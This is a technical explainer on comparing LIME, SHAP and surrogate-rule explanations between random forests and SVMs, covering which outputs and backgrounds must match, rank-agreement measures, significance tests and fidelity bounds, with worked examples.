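*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model near that input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and records the original model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input and keeping only a few features. The coefficients of this linear model are the importance scores.

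One example in the LIME paper was a kernel SVM that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that, for one post, the SVM relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. The SVM had no built-in score that could have shown this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

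For tables, the default LIME software, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, divides each feature's range into four bins with about equal numbers of training rows. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately and draws a value from it. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value fell into the same bin as the original. Drawing each feature separately ignores correlations, so this version also produces impossible patients. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) adds that binning before sampling makes the samples resemble the whole dataset more than the surroundings of one row, although the weighting partly corrects for this.

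Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, LIME's scores for a linear model are proportional to its coefficients, and that unused features get zero. For models built from trees, they found artefacts that can mislead. A tree's prediction jumps at its cut-offs, and if a jump falls inside the patient's own bin, samples from that bin land on both sides of it and blur the effect. A smooth SVM has no such jumps, so a difference between the LIME scores of a forest and an SVM could come from where the bins lie. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of bins would show how much this matters.

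Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives little weight to distant samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, describes the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### What has to match

SHAP or LIME scores can be compared across models only if they explain the same kind of output. An SVM produces a raw score, or margin, while a random forest produces a share of votes. Either model can also give a probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), or just a class. Suppose two models compute the same function, with log-odds equal to A + B. An analyst uses interventional SHAP to explain the row A = 2, B = 3, with (−6, 0) and (6, 0) as the background rows. If the analyst explains the first model's log-odds, A scores 2 and B scores 3. If the analyst explains the second model's probability,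 A scores about 0.43 and B about 0.07, so the two features swap ranks even though the models are identical.

| Output explained | Background average | Output for this row | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.425 | 0.068 |
| Class (1 or 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the analyst explained the log-odds of one model and the probabilities of the other, B would rank first in the log-odds explanation and A in the probability explanation, even though the models are identical. B adds three points to the log-odds, but this hardly changes the average probability because both background rows are so extreme. By contrast, learning that A is 2 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88.

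Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million rows from a logistic regression with two independent features, one contributing twice as much spread to the log-odds as the other. Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds changed the top feature in 3.5% of rows and the sign of a score in 6.5%. Explaining classes instead of log-odds changed the top feature in 7% and the sign of a score in 22%. Overall importance also shifted in another simulation, where one feature was five times as important as the other for the log-odds but 6.4 times as important for the probability. When the log-odds varied very little, log-odds and probabilities gave almost the same results, because the curve that links them is nearly straight over a short range.

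Kumar and Chandran advise explaining whichever output people will use, such as the class if a bank only accepts or rejects applications. For a forest and an SVM, probability is usually the most practical choice, because a forest whose trees all vote the same way has infinite log-odds, and explaining the class misses every change that doesn't cross the cut-off. With more than two classes, the analyst must also pick the same class for both models. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that under the Shapley axioms each output of a model has its own explanation, separate from the others.

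The background rows must match as well, since they define what the prediction is compared with. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a neural network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. With the general population as the background, his age and sex had large scores. When the same prediction was explained with other older men as the background, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

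Software often picks the variant of the method automatically, so the choice is easy to overlook. It may use a fast tree algorithm for a forest and Kernel SHAP for an SVM. For the forest, interventional TreeSHAP is better than the standard variant because it is function-based. It is also exact, while Kernel SHAP has sampling noise, and noise in the SVM's scores alone would make the two models look less alike than they are. The two sets of scores need to be equally precise, even if that takes different numbers of samples.

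Finally, comparing whole models requires combining each feature's scores across many rows, using the same rule for every model. The usual rule is to average the absolute values of the scores. If a feature raises the risk by 0.3 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the average of its absolute scores is 0.3, but its plain average is 0. An analyst who used a different rule for each model could therefore make the models seem to disagree even if their scores for every row were identical.

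Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such scores, including the output, the definition of a feature, the background, the variant and the sampling. They do not present it as an established standard, but it covers most of what a comparison of models has to hold fixed.

### A comparison of text classifiers from 2019

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared built-in scores with SHAP and LIME across model types in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*. They used three tasks: classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews as positive or negative, classifying the sentiment of single sentences from SST, a standard benchmark, and telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones by paid writers. They trained linear SVMs with two kinds of penalty, XGBoost (a model that adds up many small trees), an LSTM with attention (a network that reads text word by word) and BERT (a larger network already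 trained on general text).

Each text's list contained the words with the largest absolute scores, up to ten for reviews and five for sentences. The similarity of two lists was the number of words they shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. The built-in scores were the SVM's coefficients, the average reduction in training error from XGBoost's splits, and the networks' attention weights.

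SHAP and especially LIME generally made the models look more alike than the built-in scores did. For one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant, the SVM and BERT shared only one of their top ten words ("quick") under built-in scores and three under LIME. The SVM and XGBoost shared six under built-in scores and seven under LIME. With every method, the SVM and XGBoost resembled each other more than either resembled the networks. Shortening the lists of top words did not reliably increase the overlap, so even the most important word often differed between models.

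Lai and colleagues expected two models' explanations to overlap more on texts where the models predicted the same label. This generally held for the benchmark sentences, but it did not hold for fake reviews with any method or for Yelp reviews with LIME. One possible reason is that absolute scores don't show which label a word favors. Two models can rely on the same words and predict different labels, or rely on different words and predict the same label, so label agreement is a poor guide to whether their explanations agree.

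It is unclear whether the extra similarity under LIME comes from the models or from the method. Lai and colleagues suggest that it arises because LIME depends only on how a model behaves, not on how it works inside. That is plausible, since there is little reason to expect a coefficient and an attention weight to agree even when two models behave alike. But LIME also describes every model as a weighted sum of separate words. If the LSTM treats "not good" differently from "good" and "not" on their own, and the SVM doesn't, a weighted sum cannot express the difference. Omitting such differences could account for some of the similarity.

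The study's design doesn't settle this, partly because the explanation methods were not applied to every model in the same way. LIME received probabilities from the other models but only 0.999 or 0.001 from the SVM, depending on the class, and each model type had its own variant of SHAP. These differences probably made the models look less alike, so they are unlikely to explain the extra similarity under LIME, but they may explain why SHAP showed less of it. The models also differed in accuracy. BERT classified 92.2% of the benchmark sentences correctly, and XGBoost 75.9%. The study also didn't measure variation within each model type.

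To separate the two causes, the analyst could retrain both model types on randomly shuffled labels as a control and explain them with LIME. Shuffling leaves no real pattern for both models to learn, so any overlap beyond chance between their explanations must come from the method, the texts or the way the models handle noise. If the explanations of the models trained on the real labels overlapped much more than this, the similarity would mostly come from what those models had learned.

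Later work that kept the method fixed still found large differences. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) compared logistic regression with five other model types, including random forests, for finding faulty code. About half of the features in LIME's explanations changed rank when the model type changed. With BreakDown, which adds features one at a time in a single order, about 40% changed rank. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many ranks would change between two random forests.

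### Tests against a known answer

Researchers also test the methods on data where they know how much each feature matters, because two lists can agree and both be wrong. Ayad and colleagues made 24 datasets with two features each. In half of them, the outcome depended equally on both features, and in the rest it depended only on the first. They varied the noise and the correlation between the features, trained decision trees, and explained them with six methods, including LIME and three variants of SHAP. No method matched the expected scores on average across all the datasets. The SHAP variants gave very similar scores, while LIME gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature.

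This last result seems to contradict Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that LIME gives zero importance to features a model doesn't use, probably because Ayad and colleagues' "known answer" describes the rule behind the data, not the trained tree. With noisy labels, some of their trees did split on the irrelevant feature, so a high LIME score could be correct for those trees. They also set the irrelevant feature's expected importance equal to its correlation with the relevant one. By that standard, a score of zero from interventional SHAP would count as an error, so their tests are more informative about the data than about which features the models rely on.

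A better test for comparing models checks explanations against a clue the models are known to use. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which researchers add an artificial clue to the training data, check that the trained model uses it, and then see whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. Running this protocol on both a forest and an SVM would show whether a method works equally well for both. If the method ranked the clue near the top for the forest but not for the SVM, even though both models used it, the scores would show a difference that does not exist.

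### When two methods disagree about one model

SHAP and LIME often rank the features of a single model differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. The researchers also compared six methods on tables, news texts and images. On the news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

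Explanation methods often disagree less on tabular data. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict severe weather and freezing roads. On average, two methods shared about six of their top ten features but gave the same rank to only two or three.

None of these differences can come from a change in what the model relies on, because the model stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey argue that many of them are to be expected, since the methods compute different quantities. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, background and rule for filling in missing values, and that sampling noise is small. Only the disagreement that remains after these checks needs a deeper explanation.

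Comparing two models requires keeping the explanation method the same and changing only the model. An analyst who uses SHAP for the forest and LIME for the SVM changes both at once. If the two lists then share six of their top ten features, the mismatch is not evidence that the models differ, because Flora and colleagues found no more overlap than that between two methods on a single model. It is safer to explain both models with SHAP, then both with LIME, and compare the models within each method. If the forest and the SVM differ on the same features both times, the choice of method is unlikely to be the cause.

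## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once a forest and an SVM each have a list of importance scores, the analyst needs to measure how similar the lists are. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026) compares several model types on data about spinning very thin fibres. All the models ranked the same feature first, but the average rank correlation between them was only 0.58.

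An invented example shows how the measures work. A lender trains a forest and an SVM to predict which borrowers will default, and the two models rank six features as follows.

| Feature | Rank in the forest | Rank in the SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | 2 | 4 |
| Income | 3 | 2 |
| Years employed | 4 | 3 |
| Age | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode | 6 | 6 |

The SVM puts debt ratio two places lower, which moves income and years employed up by one place each.

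### Overlap among the top features

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information in an explanation. They typically looked at five to ten features. Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. With k = 3, the forest and the SVM share late payments and income, so the overlap is 2/3. Jaccard similarity divides the same number by the count of distinct features across both lists, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. For two lists of equal length, you can compute either measure from the other, so reporting both adds no information. But a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 in one study does not mean the same level of agreement as an overlap of 0.5 in another.

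Both measures ignore the order within the top k and everything ranked below k. Debt ratio just misses the SVM's top three, and the overlap would be the same if it had come last. The result therefore depends heavily on k. The overlap is 1 for k = 1 (top-1 agreement), 0.5 for k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3 and 1 again for k = 4. An analyst should choose k in advance or report results for several values of k.

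Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions, including rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. In the example, only late payments qualifies, so top-3 rank agreement is 1/3. This measure can be too harsh, because moving one feature from the bottom of a list to the top shifts all the others down and can reduce agreement to zero.

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both models. Suppose the table describes one applicant. Late payments raise the predicted risk in both models, but income lowers it in the forest and raises it in the SVM. Top-3 sign agreement is then 1/3. This measure suits single predictions, because averages of absolute scores have no sign. It does not detect differences in order or any change of sign outside the top k.

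### Correlation between full rankings

Spearman's rho uses the whole ranking. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the credit example are 4, 1 and 1, so rho is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Rho is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones. Because rho squares the differences, one large move lowers it more than several small moves with the same total.

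Kendall's tau counts pairs of features instead. Six features form 15 pairs, and the two models order 13 of them the same way. They disagree on whether debt ratio ranks above income and whether it ranks above years employed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. It is easier to interpret than rho because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, here 87%. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same two lists, so a tau of 0.73 doesn't mean less agreement than a rho of 0.83.

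Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. Mitra and Gilpin (2023), in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*, illustrate this with a list of five features. Swapping the top two lowers Spearman's rho to 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two, though most users would care far more about a change at the top.

### A measure weighted towards the top

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. It calculates the top-k overlap at every depth and takes a weighted average:

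RBO = (1 − p)·(A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the overlap for k = 1, A₂ for k = 2, and so on. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The overlaps in the credit example are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and then 1 at every greater depth, so RBO is 0.83. In the list of five features, swapping the bottom two gives an RBO of 0.98, and swapping the top two gives 0.5.

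The choice of p matters. Webber and colleagues had in mind lists that can be almost endless, such as search results, and *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) uses p = 0.9 in an example with such data. With only six features, p = 0.9 puts 59% of the weight on depth six and beyond, where both lists contain every feature and so must agree. This raises RBO for the credit example to 0.93. Random rankings also get a positive RBO, so zero does not represent chance agreement.

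### Distance between the scores

All these measures discard the scores themselves. Suppose the forest's scores, in the order of the table, are 0.30, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, and the SVM gives debt ratio 0.09, income 0.11 and years employed 0.10, with the rest unchanged. No feature's score differs by more than 0.02 between the models, and the average absolute difference is 0.007. The rankings differ only because three features are almost equally important. Rankings can also agree when the scores differ substantially. If the SVM gave late payments 0.12 instead of 0.30, the feature would still rank first, even though the forest's score for it is two and a half times as large.

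In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists said that scores from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. This objection doesn't apply when one method explains the same output of both models against the same background. But if one model's probabilities all stay closer to the average, its scores will tend to be smaller. Dividing each score by the model's total removes this effect but also hides a real difference in how strongly the models respond to their inputs. The distance between two models' scores depends mostly on the few largest scores, and a distance of 0.007 is hard to judge without knowing the distance between two forests.

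| Measure | Forest and SVM | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 1 | 0.17 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

### Many unimportant features

With many features, rho and tau mostly reflect how the models rank the unimportant ones, which can make agreement look too high or too low. Suppose two models with 50 features agree only on which 25 are more important, and order the features at random within each half. On average, their rho is 0.75, but their top-five lists share only one feature. If two models instead have the same top five features in the same order, but rank the other 45 in unrelated orders because all their scores are near zero, rho is only 0.27 on average.

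*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows both effects in rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. Ranking by number of incoming links and ranking by PageRank, Google's original measure, gave top-20 lists with 18 pages in common, but tau was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, tau was 0.31. Two other measures had a tau of 0.92 but no pages in common in their top 20.

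*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) found the same problem in feature rankings. Its models used 47 features to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air. Between models of different types, rho was between 0.83 and 0.98, but the average top-5 Jaccard was only 0.44. Between retrained models of the same type, rho was lower, averaging 0.76 to 0.79 for forests and boosted trees, but the top-5 Jaccards were much higher, at 0.76 and 0.80. Going by rho alone, a forest would seem more similar to other types of model than to another forest.

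According to Balfaqih and Arief, the unimportant features raised rho between different models, because all the models agreed that most features barely mattered, and lowered it within each type, because the order of those features changed with each retraining. The comparison was also uneven, because they averaged the importance scores over 20 runs before comparing different models but used single runs within each type. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown show in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho* that averaging the ranks from K independent rankings raises their stability from Φ to (K − 1 + Φ)/K. Averaging 20 rankings with a stability of 0.79 would raise it to 0.99. Averaging scores should have a similar effect, so it probably raised the rhos between models relative to those within each type.

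One remedy is to calculate rho only on the top features. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) did this for the built-in scores of a linear model and a forest. On a dataset with 30 features, rho was 0.29 for all features and 0.50 for the linear model's top ten. The top-ten rho varied about twice as much between random splits of the data, because it used fewer features. Choosing the ten from the linear model alone leaves out any feature that only the forest ranks highly. Using the top features of either model avoids this but lowers the correlation, since a feature can qualify with a high rank in one list and a low rank in the other. Reporting a top-k measure next to rho is simpler.

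### Ties

Ties are common when models ignore some features. Suppose a forest uses only the first five of 50 columns, and a linear SVM with a penalty that removes features uses only the next five. Each model gives a score of zero to the 45 features it doesn't use. If the software breaks ties by column order, both lists get nearly the same arbitrary order, and rho can be as high as 0.99 for two models that use none of the same features. If tied features share their average rank instead, as they should, rho is −0.11.

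Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document number inflated RBO between search engines' results in the same way. Breaking them at random avoids the bias but adds noise. In statistics, a tie usually means that the true order is unknown, and two common versions of Kendall's tau handle this case. Tau-a is the average over all ways of breaking the ties. Tau-b also corrects for the information lost to ties, so two identical lists with ties still score 1. Tau-b is the better choice here, because neither model's list is a reference for the other. Corsi and Urbano provide the same two versions for RBO. Ties also affect top-k lists, because when several features tie at the cut-off, the choice of which ones to include is arbitrary.

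### Why beating chance is too weak a test

If two models each picked k of n features at random, they would share k²/n features on average, as Kuncheva explains in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. With six features and k = 3, they would share 1.5 on average, or half of each model's picks. Half of all random pairs would share at least two of their three picks, so the observed overlap of 2/3 is no evidence of agreement. The full rankings give stronger evidence, since only 21 of the 720 possible orders, about 3%, would give a rho of 0.83 or more.

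If r is the number of shared features, Kuncheva's corrected index is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

The corrected score is 1 for identical lists and 0 on average for random ones. In this example it is (2 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) = 1/3. Jaccard similarity lacks this correction, so it rises as k approaches n, even for random lists. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures on every pair of sets that can be drawn from seven features, and finds that leaving out the correction changes the results greatly. Its adjusted measures also take similar features into account. Ordinary overlap counts two features that can substitute for each other as a complete mismatch, as with the models that each read a different thermometer.

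The correction makes results with different k and n easier to compare, but random rankings still aren't a useful benchmark. Two models that predict well have learned from the same data, so nobody expects their rankings to be unrelated. Two of Bensmail's refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes, roughly 80 times the average of 0.11 for random lists. A forest and an SVM could exceed chance by as much and still rely on largely different genes.

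### Comparing agreement across types with agreement within each type

It is more useful to compare a forest's agreement with an SVM to the agreement between two forests and between two SVMs. The analyst can do this with the resampling design described earlier, here with 10 resamples. The 10 forests form 45 pairs, and so do the 10 SVMs. There are 100 pairs of a forest and an SVM, but the analyst excludes the 10 in which both models come from the same resample, leaving 90 cross-type pairs. Two models trained on the same rows share the random quirks of that sample, which can raise their agreement, and no two forests or two SVMs share a resample.

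Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured agreement within and between methods over 100 random splits. But they compared different methods on the same split, which favours agreement between methods. Their methods also combined different models with different kinds of importance score, so low agreement between methods could come from the models or the scores.

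Suppose the average tau is 0.85 between forests, 0.90 between SVMs and 0.80 between the types. The gap is the mean of the two within-type averages minus the cross-type average:

(0.85 + 0.90)/2 − 0.80 = 0.075

Here, swapping a forest for an SVM changes the ranking only slightly more than retraining the forest on new rows does. If the cross-type average were 0.50, the gap would be 0.375, and the type of model would affect the ranking much more than the sample would.

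To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the analyst swaps the labels "forest" and "SVM" within some of the resamples and recalculates the gap. Swapping within resamples keeps one model from every resample in each group. If model type made no difference to the rankings, every arrangement of the labels would be equally likely. Ten resamples allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and the average gap over all of them is zero. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one. Swapping every label gives the same gap as swapping none, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

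The p-value depends on how much the taus vary within each of the three groups of pairs, as well as on the averages. If they vary little, even the gap of 0.075 can be highly significant, so the analyst should also report the size of the gap. *On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings* (Mania, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) helps to interpret that size. It develops a similar test for independent groups of rankings and finds, for example, that men and women rank six sources of science news differently. The test statistic is twice the gap. With Kendall's tau, its expected value depends only on how often each group ranks one item above another. By the paper's formula, a gap of 0.075 means that the chance of ranking one feature above another typically differs by about 19 percentage points between the two types (as a root mean square over all pairs of features). For a gap of 0.375, the difference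 is about 43 points.

The test can miss differences. Suppose one type produces only the order A, B, C and its reverse, equally often, and the other produces all six orders equally often. For both types, each feature then ranks above any other half the time, so a test based on tau finds no difference. Mania and colleagues show that another similarity measure, which shrinks exponentially with the number of pairs in opposite orders, can detect any difference between two distributions of rankings. Tau is probably enough for most comparisons of models, because they mainly concern which features usually rank higher.

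The comparison can also mislead when one model type's rankings are noisier than the other's. If forests agree with each other at only 0.50 and SVMs at 0.90, the expected cross-type agreement can't be higher than √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.67, whether the measure is rho or tau. A cross-type average of 0.65 would be almost as high as possible, even though it is far below the SVMs' 0.90. The analyst should therefore report all three averages, not only the gap. The resamples come from one dataset, so the result applies to models trained on that dataset and may not hold for new data from the same source.

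### Thousands of pairs from a few models

A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, but these contain no more information than the 100 rankings. Nogueira and colleagues prove this point for Spearman's rho. The average rho over all pairs of rankings equals

1 − (average variance of a feature's rank) / ((n² − 1)/12)

where the variance is taken across the models. One of their examples has three rankings of five features. The ranks have variances of 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the average is 0.267, and the formula gives 1 − 0.267/2 = 0.87. The three pairwise rhos are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which also average 0.87. Each feature contributes only as many ranks as there are models, however many pairs the analyst forms from them.

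Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the average look more precise than it is. If the variation comes mostly from a few unusual models, the standard error can be too small by a factor of up to √(M − 1), where M is the number of models. This factor is 3 for 10 models and about 10 for 100. It is better to leave out one resample at a time, along with both its models, and measure how much the averages change. The label swaps also avoid the problem, because they move whole models rather than single pairs.

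Comparing one random forest and one SVM on 5,000 applicants produces 5,000 pairs of rankings, but they all come from the same two models. The analyst can estimate precisely how well these two models' rankings agree across applicants, but not how well the rankings of forests and SVMs agree in general.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A ranking also doesn't show how close its scores are. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, for example, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) repeatedly explained a model trained on bike rentals, each time on 50 random rows. Two features appeared in one order in 69% of samples and in the reverse order in 29%. With so few rows, two identical models could seem to disagree about these features if the analyst explained each on different rows.

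Their solution is a confidence interval for each feature's rank. The method compares every pair of features with a paired t-test across the explained rows and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that are significantly more important, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% probability that every interval contains its feature's true rank, which is the rank that the same model and explanation method would give with unlimited rows.

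In the credit example, the tests might find significant differences between every pair of features except those among debt ratio, income and years employed. These three would each have the interval 2 to 4. If this held for both models, their rankings would differ only within these intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini also define a top-k set that includes every feature whose interval reaches the top k. For k = 3, this set would contain the same four features for both models, although the plain top-3 overlap is only 2/3.

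These intervals account only for the uncertainty from choosing which rows to explain. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, address the noise from random sampling inside SHAP and LIME. They provide tests of whether the top K features and their order are likely to be correct despite this noise, and algorithms that find the top K with a limited error rate.

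Both methods keep the model fixed, so an interval can be narrow even if retraining would change the ranking completely. The 10 resamples show how much the ranking varies with retraining. If debt ratio ranks between second and fifth across the 10 forests, its fourth place in one SVM is not unusual. Ten values are too few for a reliable 95% interval, so reporting the ranks themselves is better.

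## Comparing the rules that imitate each model

Importance scores show how much each feature matters to a model, but not how the model combines the features. Suppose two models predict loan defaults from two yes-or-no features, late payments and high debt. One predicts default for applicants with both problems, the other for applicants with at least one. If each problem independently affects half of the applicants, both models have the same average absolute SHAP scores, although they disagree about half of the applicants.

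The two models are easy to tell apart when written out as rules. A real forest or SVM has no such short description, but an analyst can train a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree, to imitate its outputs. Comparing the forest's surrogate with the SVM's can reveal differences in thresholds and combinations, as long as each surrogate imitates its model closely enough.

### Training and checking the surrogates

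The analyst labels a set of inputs, such as the training rows, with the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes, then trains a small tree on them to imitate the forest. The analyst does the same with the SVM's predictions, using the same inputs, tree algorithm and size limit.

The tree can be replaced by a rule list, a chain of if-then rules in which the first match decides the prediction. Lists are harder to compare because each rule after the first applies only when no rule above it matches. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, call these unwritten conditions implicit antecedents. Because of them, the fifth rules of two lists can have the same wording but apply to different people.

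The next step is to measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as its model. This requires inputs that were not used to train the models or the surrogates. For example, the rules from Bologna and Hayashi's method agree with the model on 100% of the training rows by design, but some new rows match no rule, and others match only rules that give a different class from the model.

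Fidelity has the same weakness as accuracy when one class is rare, because a tree that never predicts that class can still score highly. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) therefore offers a useful alternative for two classes, the F1 score, with the model's predictions treated as the truth. With the rare class as the positive class, F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so a tree that never predicts it scores 0.

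Surrogates limited to the same size usually differ in fidelity. Bologna and Hayashi extracted rules from neural networks, boosted trees and a modified SVM on 25 two-class problems, and the simpler a model's rules were, the higher their fidelity tended to be. The surrogate's shape also affects fidelity. A tree's splits run parallel to the axes, like those inside a forest, while an SVM's boundary can slant or curve, so a tree has to approximate it in steps. A small tree may imitate the forest better for this reason alone. It helps to repeat the comparison with several size limits and report the fidelity of both surrogates each time.

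### Extraction from outputs or from a model's parts

Trepan is the best-known method that needs only a model's outputs. Craven and Shavlik developed it for neural networks in the 1990s and described it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree has only a few rows of data for choosing each split near the bottom. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and using the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

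Trepan also expands the node where a split could improve fidelity most. To find it, Trepan estimates the share of inputs that reach each node and multiplies it by the tree's rate of disagreement with the network on those inputs. If 20% of inputs reach a node and the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of them, a perfect subtree there would raise fidelity by six percentage points. The algorithm stops at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments, or earlier if the network assigns nearly all inputs in each leaf to the same class.

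Craven and Shavlik noted that the method would work for other opaque models, because it uses the network only to answer queries. In *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007) applied it to SVMs, along with G-REX, which searches for rules by simulated evolution. They tested several extraction methods on public datasets and looked at medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where users need to understand the model. The rules were only slightly less accurate than the SVMs, which makes them useful as predictors, but rules can be accurate without following the SVM closely.

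Learning theory can help determine how many labelled inputs an extraction needs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents an algorithm based on Trepan that uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning to estimate the sizes of the training set and the tree. If a forest or SVM makes predictions quickly, an analyst can also keep adding inputs until fidelity on new rows stops rising.

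Other methods derive rules from a model's internal parts. For SVMs, some build boxes or ellipsoids in feature space from the support vectors and turn each one into a rule. Bologna and Hayashi point out that in two of these methods, every rule includes every feature, so the rules are hard to understand. Such rules also do little to show which features the SVM relies on.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes inTrees, a method that treats each path through a tree in the forest as a candidate rule. It removes redundant conditions, then builds a rule list by repeatedly choosing the rule with the lowest error on the rows not yet covered. Ties go to rules that cover more rows, and then to shorter ones. The rules come from the forest, but inTrees computes both their errors and their predictions from the true outcomes, so they need not match the forest's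 predictions.

SIRUS also takes its rules from a forest, but keeps those that recur in many of the trees. To make exact repeats more likely, it allows numerical splits only at a fixed set of quantiles. Mairhöfer and colleagues used SIRUS as a surrogate by having it train a new forest on the predictions of the forest they wanted to explain. Used this way, SIRUS needs only a model's outputs, so it could also imitate an SVM's scores.

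An analyst who applied inTrees to the forest and Trepan to the SVM would change both the model and the extraction method. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a method generalizable if it only queries the model, since it then works for any type of model. Comparing different types of model requires a generalizable method. Such a method is also function-based if the analyst uses the same inputs and random seed for both models.

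### How fidelity limits the conclusion

Suppose the forest and the SVM produce the same small tree, with 92% fidelity to the forest and 90% to the SVM. When the two models disagree about an applicant, the tree must differ from at least one of them. It differs from the forest on 8% of inputs and from the SVM on 10%, so the models can disagree on up to 18% of inputs.

With two classes, the models disagree exactly where the tree matches one of them and not the other. Their disagreement therefore also has a lower limit of 2% of inputs, reached when the 8% lies entirely inside the 10%. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the models disagree on 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.10, or 16.4% of inputs.

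If the surrogates differ, the general form of the limit is

P(f ≠ g) ≤ P(f ≠ s) + P(s ≠ t) + P(t ≠ g)

Here s is the surrogate of model f, t is the surrogate of model g, and P is the share of inputs. By the same reasoning, two surrogates with fidelities of 92% and 90% can differ on up to 18% of the test inputs even if the models agree on all of them. A difference of up to 18% between the surrogates may therefore come from errors in the imitation.

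The analyst can find out how often the models disagree by comparing their predictions directly, without surrogates. The limit matters because it shows how much of the models' behaviour the surrogates could leave out. If the models disagree on 6% of applicants and the same tree is the surrogate for both, the tree matches exactly one model on each of those applicants. Its average fidelity to the two models is therefore 50% on that 6%, however high it is overall.

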